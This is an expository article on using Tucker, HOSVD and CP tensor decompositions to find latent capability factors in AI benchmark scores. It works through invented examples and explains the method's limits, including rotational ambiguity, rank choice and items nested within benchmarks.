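# Tucker Decomposition of AI Evaluation Scores: Latent Capability Factors and Where the Method Fails

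## Benchmark scores as arrays and the idea of a few underlying factors

Tucker decomposition is a statistical method for summarising a large array of numbers with three or more dimensions. It replaces the array with a few components for each dimension and a small core array that links the components. In AI evaluation, the numbers are test scores. Researchers who use this family of methods hope that the components represent underlying capabilities, so that a few traits, such as general ability and a leaning towards coding, would explain a system's results on a hundred tests.

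A model is a particular version of a trained AI system, now usually a large language model. A benchmark is a standard test for such systems, and an item is a single question or task in it. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has thousands of multiple-choice items on 57 subjects. Answers are often graded only as right or wrong, in which case the benchmark score is the percentage of items the model answered correctly.

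### From tables to boxes

Benchmark scores form a table, or matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) builds such a matrix for 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, with every score in percent. Only 42% of the cells are filled. The gaps follow a pattern because evaluators stop running old, easy benchmarks on new models, and the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out. So the MMLU column is 77% full, while the column for SWE-bench Verified, a more recent test of software repair, is 21% full.

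Larger tables tend to be emptier. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. The raw table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. Merging near-duplicates and dropping the sparsest rows and columns left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of the 11,172 cells filled (23.3%).

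The same model can also get different scores on the same benchmark depending on how much reasoning effort the evaluator allows, how the prompt is worded, and which harness is used (the software that feeds tasks to a model and, in tests of agents, gives it tools). Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one standard setting per model and noted the details beside the score. This is sensible for building a table of models and benchmarks, but it leaves out evaluation settings as a further dimension of the data.

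Suppose instead that an evaluator ran every model on every benchmark under each of three harnesses. The scores would form a three-dimensional array, with models along one dimension, benchmarks along another and harnesses along the third. *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, a standard survey by Kolda and Bader, defines a tensor as a multidimensional array. Its dimensions are called modes. A score tensor is an array of scores with three or more modes. Fixing one harness in the example gives a slice of the tensor, which is an ordinary table of models and benchmarks.

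The third mode could be repeated runs, prompts or judges instead of harnesses. Individual items are harder to use, even though they seem the most natural choice, because each belongs to only one benchmark. Krakauer describes his data as models by benchmarks by time, but each model has a single release date, so the data are still a two-way table with its rows sorted by date.

### Low rank in a small example

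The idea of a few underlying factors is easiest to see in two dimensions, as in the table below, which uses invented data. Each of the four models has two numbers: a general strength, and a lean that is positive for models that favour knowledge and negative for models that favour coding. Each benchmark also has two numbers, in brackets at the head of its column, that measure how much it draws on the general strength and on the lean.

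| Model | General strength | Lean | Knowledge (10, 4) | Science (10, 0) | Coding (10, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 84 | 80 | 76 |
| B | 6 | −1 | 56 | 60 | 64 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 24 | 20 | 16 |

To get a score, multiply the model's general strength by the benchmark's first number, multiply the lean by the second number, and add. Model B's coding score is 6 × 10 + (−1) × (−4) = 64. In symbols,

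score of model i on benchmark j = a(i,1) · b(j,1) + a(i,2) · b(j,2).

The rank of a table is the smallest number of such products that reproduces every cell, so this table has rank 2. Real scores never fit exactly, so in practice "low rank" means that a few products come close. With four models and three benchmarks, a rank-2 description takes 2 × (4 + 3) = 14 numbers, more than the 12 scores it reproduces. For a table as large as that of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, it takes 2 × (84 + 133) = 434 numbers, far fewer than the table's 11,172 cells.

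In practice the analyst doesn't know the strengths and demands in advance and has to recover them from the scores. The standard tool is singular value decomposition, which splits any complete table into a sum of products like those above and sorts them from largest to smallest. Each product has a singular value that measures its size. The decomposition is useful because the first q products add up to a table that is as close to the original as any table of rank q can be, measured by the sum of squared differences between corresponding cells (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*).

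Principal component analysis is the same computation after subtracting each column's average from the table. The first principal component is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, and each later component is the combination on which they differ most among those uncorrelated with all earlier ones. The weights are called loadings. Reversing the signs of all the loadings in a component gives an equivalent component, so one with coding positive and knowledge negative is equivalent to the one with all its signs reversed.

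The usual measure of success is "variance explained". The squared distance of each score from its column's average is summed over the whole table, and the share of this total that a component reproduces is the variance it explains. In the invented table, each benchmark averages 50 and the total is 6,128. General strength accounts for 6,000 of this, or 97.9%, and the lean accounts for the other 128, or 2.1%.

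The lean alone accounts for the eight-point gap between model B's knowledge and coding scores, which would matter to someone choosing a model for programming. Its share is only 2.1% because the four models differ so much in general strength. A high figure for the first component can therefore reflect the range of models in the table as much as the nature of their abilities. Krakauer raises a version of this problem with real data. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so a table that spans several years mixes early models that are bad at everything with late ones that are good at everything, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

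Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, found in a single rock fissure in Wales and thought to come from an early mammal, *Kuehneotherium*. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and all its loadings have the same sign, so it is a kind of weighted average that measures overall size. The second explains 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, which is an aspect of shape. This second component, rather than size, separates a compact cluster of teeth, probably from one species of *Kuehneotherium*, from a broader group that seems to belong to some other animal.

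Analysts often divide each benchmark's column of scores by its standard deviation, because otherwise a test with scores from 5 to 95 would dominate the squared distances over one with scores from 80 to 90. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks. Krakauer does this for five benchmarks (MMLU, two tests of mathematics, one of coding and one of science) and the 19 models with scores on all five. The first component has a variance of 4.50 out of a possible 5, which gives his figure of 90%. Its loadings all lie between 0.44 and 0.46, and equal loadings would each be 0.447, so this "general factor" is very nearly the plain average of the five standardised scores.

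### Where the three-way version came from

Hitchcock (1927), in *The Expression of a Tensor or a Polyadic as a Sum of Products*, worked out how to write a multidimensional array as a sum of simple products, the same kind of sum that defines the rank of a table. A three-way array has more than one sensible notion of rank. *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* points out that the papers in which Hitchcock defined tensor rank also contain what mathematicians now call multilinear rank, a separate count of components for each mode. In 1944, the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed analysing data along several axes. According to Kolda and Bader, neither man's idea attracted much attention until the 1960s, when Ledyard Tucker took up the problem.

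Tucker trained as an electrical engineer and learned factor analysis, the search for a few hidden variables behind many test scores, as an assistant to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in Chicago. He later ran statistical analysis at the Educational Testing Service before moving to the University of Illinois. Ordinary factor analysis often could not handle his data without first collapsing one of its dimensions. Green (1980) writes affectionately in *Ledyard R Tucker's Affair With Psychometrics* that when factor analysis could not solve a problem, Tucker changed the method until it could. He developed three-mode factor analysis in this way, for data from several tests given to several people under several conditions.

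The fullest early account is Tucker's *Some Mathematical Notes on Three-Mode Factor Analysis* (1966). Tucker introduced the word "mode" in a 1964 chapter, and the 1966 paper repeats his definition, "a set of indices by which data might be classified". His opening example is a group of people who take a battery of tests, which gives a table with two modes, people and tests. If they repeat the tests on several occasions, the occasions become a third mode and the table becomes a three-dimensional array. He also had in mind several raters scoring people on a list of traits, which is similar to the current practice of having several judges grade a model's answers.

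Tucker's model gives each mode its own small set of components and links the sets through what he called the core matrix, a small three-way array with one entry for each combination of components. He suggested interpreting the components as idealised members of their mode. For example, 200 real people might be described as blends of three or four ideal people, and the real tests and occasions as blends of a few ideal ones. Each entry in the core is then the score of one ideal person on one ideal test on one ideal occasion. A Tucker model of evaluation scores would have the same structure, with models, benchmarks and harnesses in place of people, tests and occasions.

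*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, shows what the third mode might add. It analyses a table with 16 rows and 54 columns, in which each row pairs a model with a harness. Tucker called this a combination mode, which folds two modes into one so that a three-way array can be written as a table. Eight of the rows share the same harness, and in those the first component explains 73.7% of the variance. Over all sixteen rows, the first component explains 67.1% and the second 10.1%, and the paper interprets the first as an axis for model capability and the second as an axis for the harness. That may be right, but the second component already explained 8.2% when the harness did not vary, so its size is weak evidence that it represents the harness. A three-way model would give harnesses their own components, if the evaluators had run enough of the models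 under enough of the harnesses.

Researchers were slow to adopt the technique. Kolda and Bader recall that Tucker worried a calculation on a 300-by-300 matrix might be too much for the computers of 1966. In 1980, Green still described the technique as "gradually gaining favor as more people start to understand it". It later spread through chemistry, signal processing and computer vision.

### What evaluators want from a summary

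Money is the most immediate reason. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that Kimi K2.5 alone was released with results on 43 benchmarks, and that developers run the same tests many more times during training, which can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Much of this testing is redundant. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) assembled the results of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that models with high scores in college chemistry usually have high scores in high-school chemistry too. Two components explain 90% of the variance in that table. If benchmarks overlap this much, an evaluator can run a few well-chosen ones and predict scores on the others.

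The same reasoning can be used to predict missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores from their table and predicted them with a rank-2 model, with a median error of 4.6 points. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses the task to test a general-purpose pretrained network, which estimates a new model's missing scores from some of its known ones without further training. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can still reveal where a model fails or whether the model saw the test questions in training.

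Another motivation is to get a profile of each model instead of an average. Models B and C in the invented table are relatively better at the same things, though one scores much higher overall. A mean would show only the difference in overall level. Tucker would have sympathised, since Dorans and MacCallum (2005) write in his obituary, *Ledyard R Tucker (1910-2004)*, that for him "the average person was a myth that he avoided thinking about".

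However, the components can predict scores without meaning anything. Using them as a capability profile requires more, because someone who reads "coding ability" off a component treats it as a property of the model. Two questions bear on whether that is justified.

The factors may change when the benchmarks or the models change, because principal components depend on the table they come from. Tables of AI scores change quickly, as tests become too easy for new models and developers move to other tests. Tucker expected a short list of components only if the data included enough elements from each mode. He also did early work on measuring the agreement between factor solutions.

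A least-squares fit such as singular value decomposition has no separate term for noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that randomness in a model's sampling can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs and that a change of harness can move it by more than 5, which is as large as their typical prediction error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that statistical factor models include an error term for each benchmark, which principal component analysis leaves out. The last part of Tucker's 1966 paper similarly extends the three-mode model to allow for measurement error, for use when the sample of individuals is large.

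## How Tucker decomposition works, with a small worked example

The invented scores below form an array small enough to check by hand. Four models each attempt the same two tasks, once in English and once in translation. The design is crossed, so the array has no gaps.

| Model | Task 1, English | Task 1, translated | Task 2, English | Task 2, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
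| 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Models 1 and 2 are stronger overall and do relatively better on task 1 and in English. Models 3 and 4 are weaker and do relatively better on task 2 and in the other language. The squares of the sixteen scores add up to 6.60, the total the decomposition has to account for.

### Unfolding, mode products and the model

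Unfolding a tensor means rearranging it into an ordinary table. The table above is the mode-1 unfolding, with one row per model and one column for each combination of task and language. The mode-2 unfolding has one row per task and eight columns, one for each combination of model and language. The mode-3 unfolding has one row per language and eight columns, one for each combination of model and task. All three contain the same sixteen numbers, and the columns can be in any order as long as the analyst uses it consistently.

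The multilinear rank lists the ranks of these three tables. The mode-1 unfolding has only two distinct rows, and they are not proportional (0.95 is nearly four times 0.25, but 0.65 is not much more than 0.55), so its rank is 2. The two task rows are not proportional either, since model 1 does better on task 1 and model 3 does better on task 2. Neither are the two language rows, so the multilinear rank is (2, 2, 2). A table's row rank always equals its column rank, but the three ranks of a tensor can differ, as long as none exceeds the product of the other two.

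A mode product multiplies a tensor by a matrix along one mode. It replaces the levels of that mode with weighted combinations of them. For a matrix U with entries u(s,i), the mode-1 product is

(X ×₁ U)(s,j,k) = Σ_i u(s,i) · x(i,j,k).

If U is the single row (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the product averages over the four models and leaves a table of tasks by languages. In the example, every cell of that table is 0.60.

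The Tucker model runs this operation in the other direction, from a small core tensor up to the full array:

x_ijk ≈ Σ_p Σ_q Σ_r g_pqr · a_ip · b_jq · c_kr.

Here a_ip is the weight of model i on model component p, b_jq is the weight of task j on task component q, and c_kr is the weight of language k on language component r. The core entry g_pqr is how strongly those three components combine. In mode products, the same decomposition is X ≈ G ×₁ A ×₂ B ×₃ C, where A, B and C are the factor matrices.

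In a case this simple, an analyst can choose the components by hand. Give each mode an "average" component, with weight 1 for every level, and a "difference" component, with weights of +1 and −1. The model difference is +1 for models 1 and 2 and −1 for models 3 and 4. The task difference is +1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2, and the language difference is +1 for English and −1 for translation. Four of the eight core entries are then zero, and the other four can be put into words:

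- Average model, average task, average language: 0.60, the mean of all the scores.
- Model difference, average task, average language: 0.20. Models 1 and 2 are 0.20 above the mean and models 3 and 4 are 0.20 below it.
- Model difference, task difference, average language: 0.10. Models 1 and 2 gain 0.10 on task 1 and lose it on task 2, and models 3 and 4 do the reverse.
- Model difference, average task, language difference: 0.05. Models 1 and 2 gain 0.05 in English and lose it in translation, and again models 3 and 4 do the reverse.

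The score of model 3 on task 2 in translation is then 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.55. The entry for average model, task difference and average language is zero because the two tasks are equally hard on average across the four models.

A Tucker model of an I × J × K tensor with ranks (P, Q, R) uses PQR numbers for the core and IP + JQ + KR for the factor matrices. The example's model therefore uses 8 + 16 = 24 numbers, more than the sixteen scores it describes. A larger tensor of 100 models, 50 benchmarks and 4 harnesses holds 20,000 scores, and a model with ranks (3, 3, 2) describes it with 476 numbers. Flattening the same data into a table of 100 models by 200 benchmark-harness combinations and fitting three ordinary components would take 900. The Tucker model is smaller because it uses the same benchmark components for every harness.

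Most people use the method to compress data. In *Tensor Decompositions for Data Science*, Ballard and Kolda (2025) shrink a 2048 × 256 × 256 array of physics simulation output by a factor of 148 with an error below 1%. Test scores are much noisier and come in much smaller arrays.

### The higher-order singular value decomposition

The best-known procedure for finding the components from real data is the higher-order singular value decomposition, or HOSVD, which was the first of three methods in Tucker's 1966 paper and got its present name in 2000. It has two steps:

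1. Unfold the tensor along each mode in turn, compute the singular value decomposition of the resulting table, and keep the leading left singular vectors as the columns of that mode's factor matrix. A left singular vector assigns one weight to each row, so in the mode-1 unfolding it assigns one to each model.
2. Multiply the tensor in every mode by the transpose of that mode's factor matrix. The result is the core.

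The singular vectors within a mode are perpendicular and have length 1. The square of each singular value is the part of the total sum of squares that lies along its vector. The decomposition is exact if the analyst keeps enough vectors in each mode to match the multilinear rank. Keeping fewer gives an approximation called a truncated HOSVD.

In the example, the two squared singular values of the mode-1 unfolding are 6.42 and 0.18, the solutions of λ² − 6.60λ + 1.152 = 0. The first model component therefore accounts for 97.3% of the sum of squares. Its weights are 0.64 for models 1 and 2 and 0.31 for models 3 and 4. The second component's weights are 0.31 for models 1 and 2 and −0.64 for models 3 and 4. The first task component accounts for 97.8% of the sum of squares, and the first language component for 99.5%.

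Despite these figures, one component is not enough in the model mode. With only the first component, the reconstructed scores of models 3 and 4 are 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36, in the order of the table's columns, while the true scores are 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The ranking is reversed, so their best result (task 2 in translation) becomes their worst. The fit is still 97% because all the scores are positive and most of the sum of squares comes from their distance from zero.

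### How good the approximation is, and how to refine it

Unlike the singular value decomposition of an ordinary table, a truncated HOSVD need not be the best fit at its rank, because it chooses each mode's components without looking at the choices in the other two. There is still a guarantee. Let L be the smallest squared error that any Tucker model with the chosen ranks could achieve. For a three-way tensor,

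squared error of truncated HOSVD ≤ sum of the discarded squared singular values over the three modes ≤ 3L.

The first inequality holds because truncating each mode adds at most the sum of that mode's discarded squared singular values to the squared error. The second holds because the best Tucker model unfolds along any mode into a table of limited rank, so its squared error can't be smaller than the sum of squared singular values that the singular value decomposition discards in that mode. Ballard and Kolda state the same guarantee for the unsquared error, which is at most √3 times the smallest possible.

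With one component in each mode, the example discards squared singular values totaling 0.179, 0.144 and 0.036 in the three modes, so the squared error can't exceed 0.359. The actual squared error is 0.1794. To four decimal places, no decomposition with only one component in the model mode can have a lower error, so HOSVD is practically optimal here.

HOSVD doesn't always do this well. Fahrbach and Ghadiri (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Approximation Guarantee*, prove that the factor of 3 can't be improved. In their counterexample, a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor is zero except in four cells. Cell (1,1,1) holds a number slightly above 1, and cells (2,3,3), (3,2,3) and (3,3,2) each hold exactly 1. HOSVD must keep two of the three directions in each mode. In every mode, direction 3 has a sum of squares of 2, direction 1 has slightly more than 1, and direction 2 has exactly 1, so HOSVD drops direction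 2. Each of the three ones lies along direction 2 in one mode, so all three are lost, for a squared error of 3. Dropping direction 1 instead would lose only the cell with the largest value, for a squared error just above 1.

Alternating least squares can correct such mistakes by updating each mode's factor matrix using the other two. The usual version starts from the HOSVD. It holds the task and language factor matrices fixed, uses them to compress the tensor in those two modes, unfolds the compressed tensor by model, and takes its leading left singular vectors as the new model factor matrix. It then does the same for tasks and for languages, and repeats all three updates until the fit stops improving. When the columns of the factor matrices are perpendicular and of length 1, the squared error equals the sum of squares of the data minus that of the core. Each step therefore picks the components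 that maximize the core's sum of squares, given the other two modes.

The error never rises from one step to the next, but Kolda and Bader caution that the procedure may stop short of the best solution. Finding the best solution is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Fahrbach and Ghadiri also construct a more elaborate tensor on which this refinement ends up nearly three times worse than the optimum in squared error. Running it from several starting points is an easy precaution.

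Both procedures need a complete array. Published score tables are mostly empty, so an analyst has to either fit the model to the observed cells alone or fill in the missing scores first, and the guarantee above applies in neither case. Least squares also gives errors of the same size equal weight in every cell, which is questionable for test scores.

### Centring

The 97% in the example came mostly from the overall level of the scores. The standard fix is to subtract each column's mean over models, as in principal component analysis. Each column here has a mean of 0.60, so subtracting it removes 16 × 0.36 = 5.76 from the sum of squares and leaves 0.84. The centered scores are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 for models 1 and 2, and the same numbers with a minus sign for models 3 and 4. All four rows are now multiples of one another, so only one model component remains, and the multilinear rank falls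 to (1, 2, 2).

This kind of centring is a mode product with a matrix that subtracts the average of a set of numbers from each of them. It can't raise the rank in any mode, so it preserves the structure the Tucker model relies on.

The remaining component combines three differences between the two pairs of models, although it looks like a pure general factor because it explains all of the centred variation and its weights on the four columns are all positive. Of the 0.84, the difference in average score accounts for 0.64, the opposite leanings on the tasks for 0.16, and the opposite leanings on the languages for 0.04. The three merge because the strong models in this sample all lean the same way, and a strong model with the opposite leanings would have separated them into more than one component.

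An analyst could instead subtract each model's own average. This also removes the difference in general strength and leaves only the leanings, whose sum of squares is 0.20. The meaning of "the first component" therefore depends on the centring, and a percentage of variance is hard to interpret without knowing which centring the analyst used.

### Choosing the ranks

The analyst must also choose how many components to keep in each mode. Ballard and Kolda describe two approaches: fix the size of the core in advance, or set a maximum error and let it determine the size. To keep the relative error of a three-mode tensor at or below ε, HOSVD limits the error in each mode to ε/√3. This rule can keep more components than necessary. With a target of 20%, it keeps ranks (2, 2, 1) in the example, although one component in every mode already gives a relative error of only 16.5%.

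Another common rule keeps enough components in each mode to reach a set share of the variance, such as 95%. *Spatial-sign-based multilinear principal component analysis for tensor data* (2026) uses a rule of this type for a robust version of the method, and notes that a fixed threshold doesn't automatically recover the true rank. For instance, the true rank in the uncentred example is (2, 2, 2), but a 95% threshold selects one component per mode. A 97.5% threshold selects (2, 1, 1), which makes no sense because a second model component is redundant when there is only one task component and one language component.

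*Unveil stock correlation via a new tensor-based decomposition method* (2019) chooses its Tucker ranks with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complexity by weighing the fit against the number of estimated quantities. It uses this criterion because a simpler shortcut, which compares sets of ranks with the same total number of components, such as (2, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 2), and keeps only the one with the best fit, picks far too few components when a few of them reproduce most of the variability, as happens with uncentred scores.

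Cross-validation is a better fit for evaluators who want to predict missing scores. The analyst hides some of the cells, fits the model to the rest, and picks the ranks that predict the hidden cells best. *Robust Low-rank Tensor Decomposition with the L2 Criterion* (2022) tests this on simulated tensors of known rank, splitting the entries at random into ten groups. For one fitting method, the prediction error is lowest at the true rank. Another method predicts better at (30, 30, 30) than at the true (35, 35, 35), probably because its algorithm becomes unstable at the higher rank. So cross-validation finds the ranks at which a particular algorithm predicts well, which may not match the number of components behind the data. The search also takes a lot of computation, so the simulations kept the three ranks equal even where the true ranks were (30, 10, 5).

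*Provable Convex Co-clustering of Tensors* (2018) calls the choice of rank an open question. It tries several published methods and adds its own rule of thumb, which is to take half the square root of the number of levels in a mode and round down. That gives five components for 100 models but none for three harnesses, so the rule is of little use for the short third modes typical of evaluation data. With so few levels, a simpler option is to leave the mode uncompressed, a variant called Tucker2. The core then has one slice for each harness or language, and that mode has no components to interpret.

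### Why the axes are not determined

The components that HOSVD finds are not the only ones that fit. Take any square matrix U that has an inverse, multiply the core by U along the model mode, and replace the model factor matrix A with AU⁻¹. Two mode products in the same mode combine into one, so

(G ×₁ U) ×₁ (AU⁻¹) = G ×₁ (AU⁻¹U) = G ×₁ A.

The fitted scores are identical. If U is a rotation, the new components are the old ones rotated, and the core rotates the opposite way to compensate. The same holds for tasks and languages. In the example, this freedom makes 12 of the 24 numbers redundant, four in each mode.

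The example has two exact descriptions, one using the averages and differences chosen by hand and the other using the components from HOSVD. The table below compares their cores, with the hand-picked components scaled to length 1 so that the entries are comparable. This scaling multiplies the entries of the hand-picked core by four.

| Component of models, tasks, languages | Core from HOSVD | Core from averages and differences |
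|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2, 2, 2 | −0.02 | 0 |

The two versions differ in the fifth row. In the hand-picked version, the second model component mainly reflects general strength, with an entry of 0.80. In the HOSVD version that entry is practically zero, so the second component seems to reflect only preferences for a task or a language. The two sets of model components differ by a rotation of 19 degrees, and the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

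A third description uses ideal models, much like Tucker's idealised people. The first model component has weight 1 for models 1 and 2 and weight 0 for the others, and the second has these weights swapped. If the tasks and languages stay as they are, the core contains the scores of two ideal models, 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for one and 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 for the other. This description interprets the data in terms of two types of model, without any abilities.

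The data do determine the subspace, which is the set of all weighted combinations of the components, provided the best fit is unique. All three descriptions place the four models in the same two-dimensional space, with models 1 and 2 at one point and models 3 and 4 at another. HOSVD returns definite axes, up to sign, if the singular values within each mode are all different. It chooses them by the same largest-first convention as principal component analysis, and there is no reason to expect capabilities to line up with axes chosen this way. The choice of axes doesn't matter for compression, but it does matter for interpreting a component as a capability such as "reasoning".

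### CP decomposition and its price

CP decomposition largely avoids the problem. It writes the tensor as a sum of products,

x_ijk ≈ Σ_r a_ir · b_jr · c_kr,

which is a Tucker model with the same number of components in every mode and a core that is zero off the diagonal. The first model component combines only with the first task component and the first language component, the second only with the second, and so on. According to Kolda and Bader, Richard Harshman introduced the method in 1970 because it removed the ambiguity of two-way principal components. He applied it to recordings of different people speaking different vowels.

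It works because the third mode adds information. In each language the scores form a table built from the same components, but with different weights, and a rotated set of components would generally fit one language and fail in the other. Joseph Kruskal gave the best-known condition for this to succeed. The k-rank of a factor matrix is the largest number k such that any k of its columns are linearly independent. A CP decomposition with R components is unique, apart from the order and scaling of the components, if

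k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

For two components, this means that no factor matrix may have two proportional columns. The relative weights of the two components must differ between at least some models, some tasks and some languages.

The drawback is that the core must be diagonal. In an evaluation, each ability would have to go with exactly one pattern over tasks and one pattern over harnesses, so a coding ability that shows up differently in two kinds of harness would need two components. A Tucker core can't in general be rotated into diagonal form, so this requirement limits the data the model can fit. One diagnostic measures how close to diagonal the core would be if it were unconstrained. *Unveil stock correlation via a new tensor-based decomposition method* describes the usual practice as taking the largest number of components that keeps the diagnostic between 80 and 100.

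The four-model example fails the requirement. Each score in it equals the model's average (0.80 or 0.40), plus or minus 0.10 for the task, plus or minus 0.05 for the language. This is a sum of three products, and it has the form that Kolda and Bader use to illustrate degeneracy, where a tensor needs three products but two can approximate it as closely as desired. For instance, one fit with two components has weights of 10.8 and −10 for models 1 and 2 and of −9.6 and 10 for models 3 and 4, with all the task and language weights within 1% of 1. It reproduces every score to within 0.013. Larger weights bring the fit closer still, so there is no best fit, and the two components keep growing while nearly canceling each other, which makes them impossible to interpret as abilities.

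Three components fit exactly, but they aren't unique. Kruskal's condition for uniqueness requires the k-ranks to total at least 8, and with two tasks and two languages they can total at most 7. The condition is only sufficient in general, but for two or three components it is also necessary. Centring doesn't make the components unique either. It leaves a single model component that two products share, so their model weights are proportional and the k-ranks total 5, while the condition requires 6.

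Such cases are not rare. Kolda and Bader report that about 79% of random 2 × 2 × 2 tensors have rank two and 21% have rank three, and that for some ranks, tensors without a best approximation make up a positive share of all tensors of a given size. An analyst who fits a CP model to scores should therefore check for large components of opposite sign before relying on the model's uniqueness.

### Rotation to simple structure

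Factor analysts have long handled the rotation problem by choosing, from the sets of axes that fit the data equally well, the one that is easiest to interpret. In a table of loadings, this means that each test has sizeable weights on only a few factors. In a Tucker model, one can also choose the rotation that gives the core as many zeros as possible, an idea that Kolda and Bader trace back to Tucker.

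In the example, if the first model component is each model's average score and the second is its lean (+1 for models 1 and 2, −1 for models 3 and 4), only three core entries are nonzero: one for the average, one for the lean combined with the task difference, and one for the lean combined with the language difference. No choice of axes gives fewer, because each nonzero entry contributes one product and writing this tensor as a sum takes at least three. Most people would also describe the table this way after looking at it. The other five of the eight core entries are zero, which is some evidence of real structure, because most choices of axes leave no zeros.

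But an analyst can simplify either the core or the weights. Simplifying the core gives an average and a lean, while simplifying the weights gives two types of model, the ideal models from earlier. Their weights are as simple as possible because each real model belongs entirely to one component, but all eight of their core entries are nonzero. Both versions fit perfectly, so the choice depends on the analyst's preference.

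No rotation can show that strength and lean are separate traits, either. They go together perfectly in these four models, so the scores fit two independent abilities just as well as a single process that makes a model both stronger and better suited to task 1. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to test a different model, such as a strong one that is better suited to task 2.

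## Why items nested in benchmarks do not form a true third dimension

In the example with four models, both tasks existed in both languages. Statisticians call such a design crossed, because every level of one mode occurs with every level of the other. Benchmark items are instead nested in benchmarks, because each item occurs in only one benchmark.

An analyst can still force nested items into a three-way array by numbering the items of each benchmark from 1 upwards and putting model i's score on item k of benchmark j in cell (i, j, k). A Tucker fit will run on this array and return components for all three modes. But the Tucker model's weights for the third mode, c_kr, depend on the item's number and not on its benchmark, so question 17 of every benchmark gets the same weights. These questions share only a number that someone assigned when putting the files together. One might be about contract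 law and another about the roots of a polynomial.

### A proof by renumbering

Suppose three models take two benchmarks with two items each, and a right answer scores 1.

| Model | Benchmark 1, item 1 | Benchmark 1, item 2 | Benchmark 2, item 1 | Benchmark 2, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unfolding by benchmark has one row of six scores for each benchmark. Both rows are (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), so the benchmark mode has rank 1 and a single benchmark component reproduces the data exactly.

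Swapping the item numbers in benchmark 2 changes its row to (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which is not a multiple of the other row, so the rank is 2. The multilinear rank rises from (2, 1, 2) to (2, 2, 2), although no model has changed an answer and both benchmarks contain the same questions.

In the HOSVD of the renumbered data, the extra component has weights of opposite sign on the two benchmarks and accounts for a sixth of the total sum of squares. An analyst could easily mistake it for an ability that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other.

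The swap can also change the models' weights. In the best-fitting Tucker decomposition with one component per mode, model 2's weight is 1.62 times model 1's before the swap and exactly twice model 1's after it. HOSVD gives the same model components either way, because the swap only reorders the columns of the unfolding by model.

Renumbering the items in the same way in every benchmark would be harmless, because it is a mode product with an invertible matrix, which the item weights absorb. Renumbering the items in only one benchmark is not a mode product, so no factor matrix can absorb it. Six benchmarks of ten items each have (10!)⁵, or about 6 × 10³², numberings that differ in this way, and nothing in the scores favors any of them.

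### What the repairs cost

Real benchmarks also differ in length, so the array must be padded or trimmed to make it rectangular. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on the platform Hugging Face. The shortest is IF-Eval, a test of instruction following with 531 items, and the longest is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 11,864. If every benchmark gets 11,864 positions, 71% of each model's cells are padding. Filling them with zeros records them as wrong answers and would cut the average IF-Eval score from 42% to under 2%. Treating them as missing avoids false data, but then more than half of the item positions hold only an MMLU-Pro question. Trimming all six benchmarks to 531 items discards 85% of the items. All three options still match items across benchmarks by arbitrary item numbers.

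Sorting the items of each benchmark from easiest to hardest fixes this problem, at least in the small example. The item that two models answer correctly always comes first, and the benchmark mode has rank 1 again. But position 17 now means "the 17th easiest question in its benchmark", whatever its content. If half of the models get a law question right and the other half get a coding question right, the two questions are equally difficult and sorting may pair them, even though their answer patterns are opposites. Sorting also makes average scores fall from the first position to the last in every benchmark, so a shared item component will appear even for benchmarks that have nothing in common.

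Difficulty ranks are also unstable. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 grade-school mathematics problems from MGSM in eleven languages and estimated each problem's difficulty separately in each language. A typical problem's difficulty rank had a standard deviation of 48.5 places across languages, compared with about 70 if the ranks were shuffled randomly. Difficulty rank can't reliably match a problem with its own translation, so it is a poor way to match unrelated problems.

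Dhar and colleagues also estimated discrimination, or how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings in all languages, agreement was 0.526 for difficulty but 0.185 for discrimination. So two items of equal difficulty may measure ability very differently.

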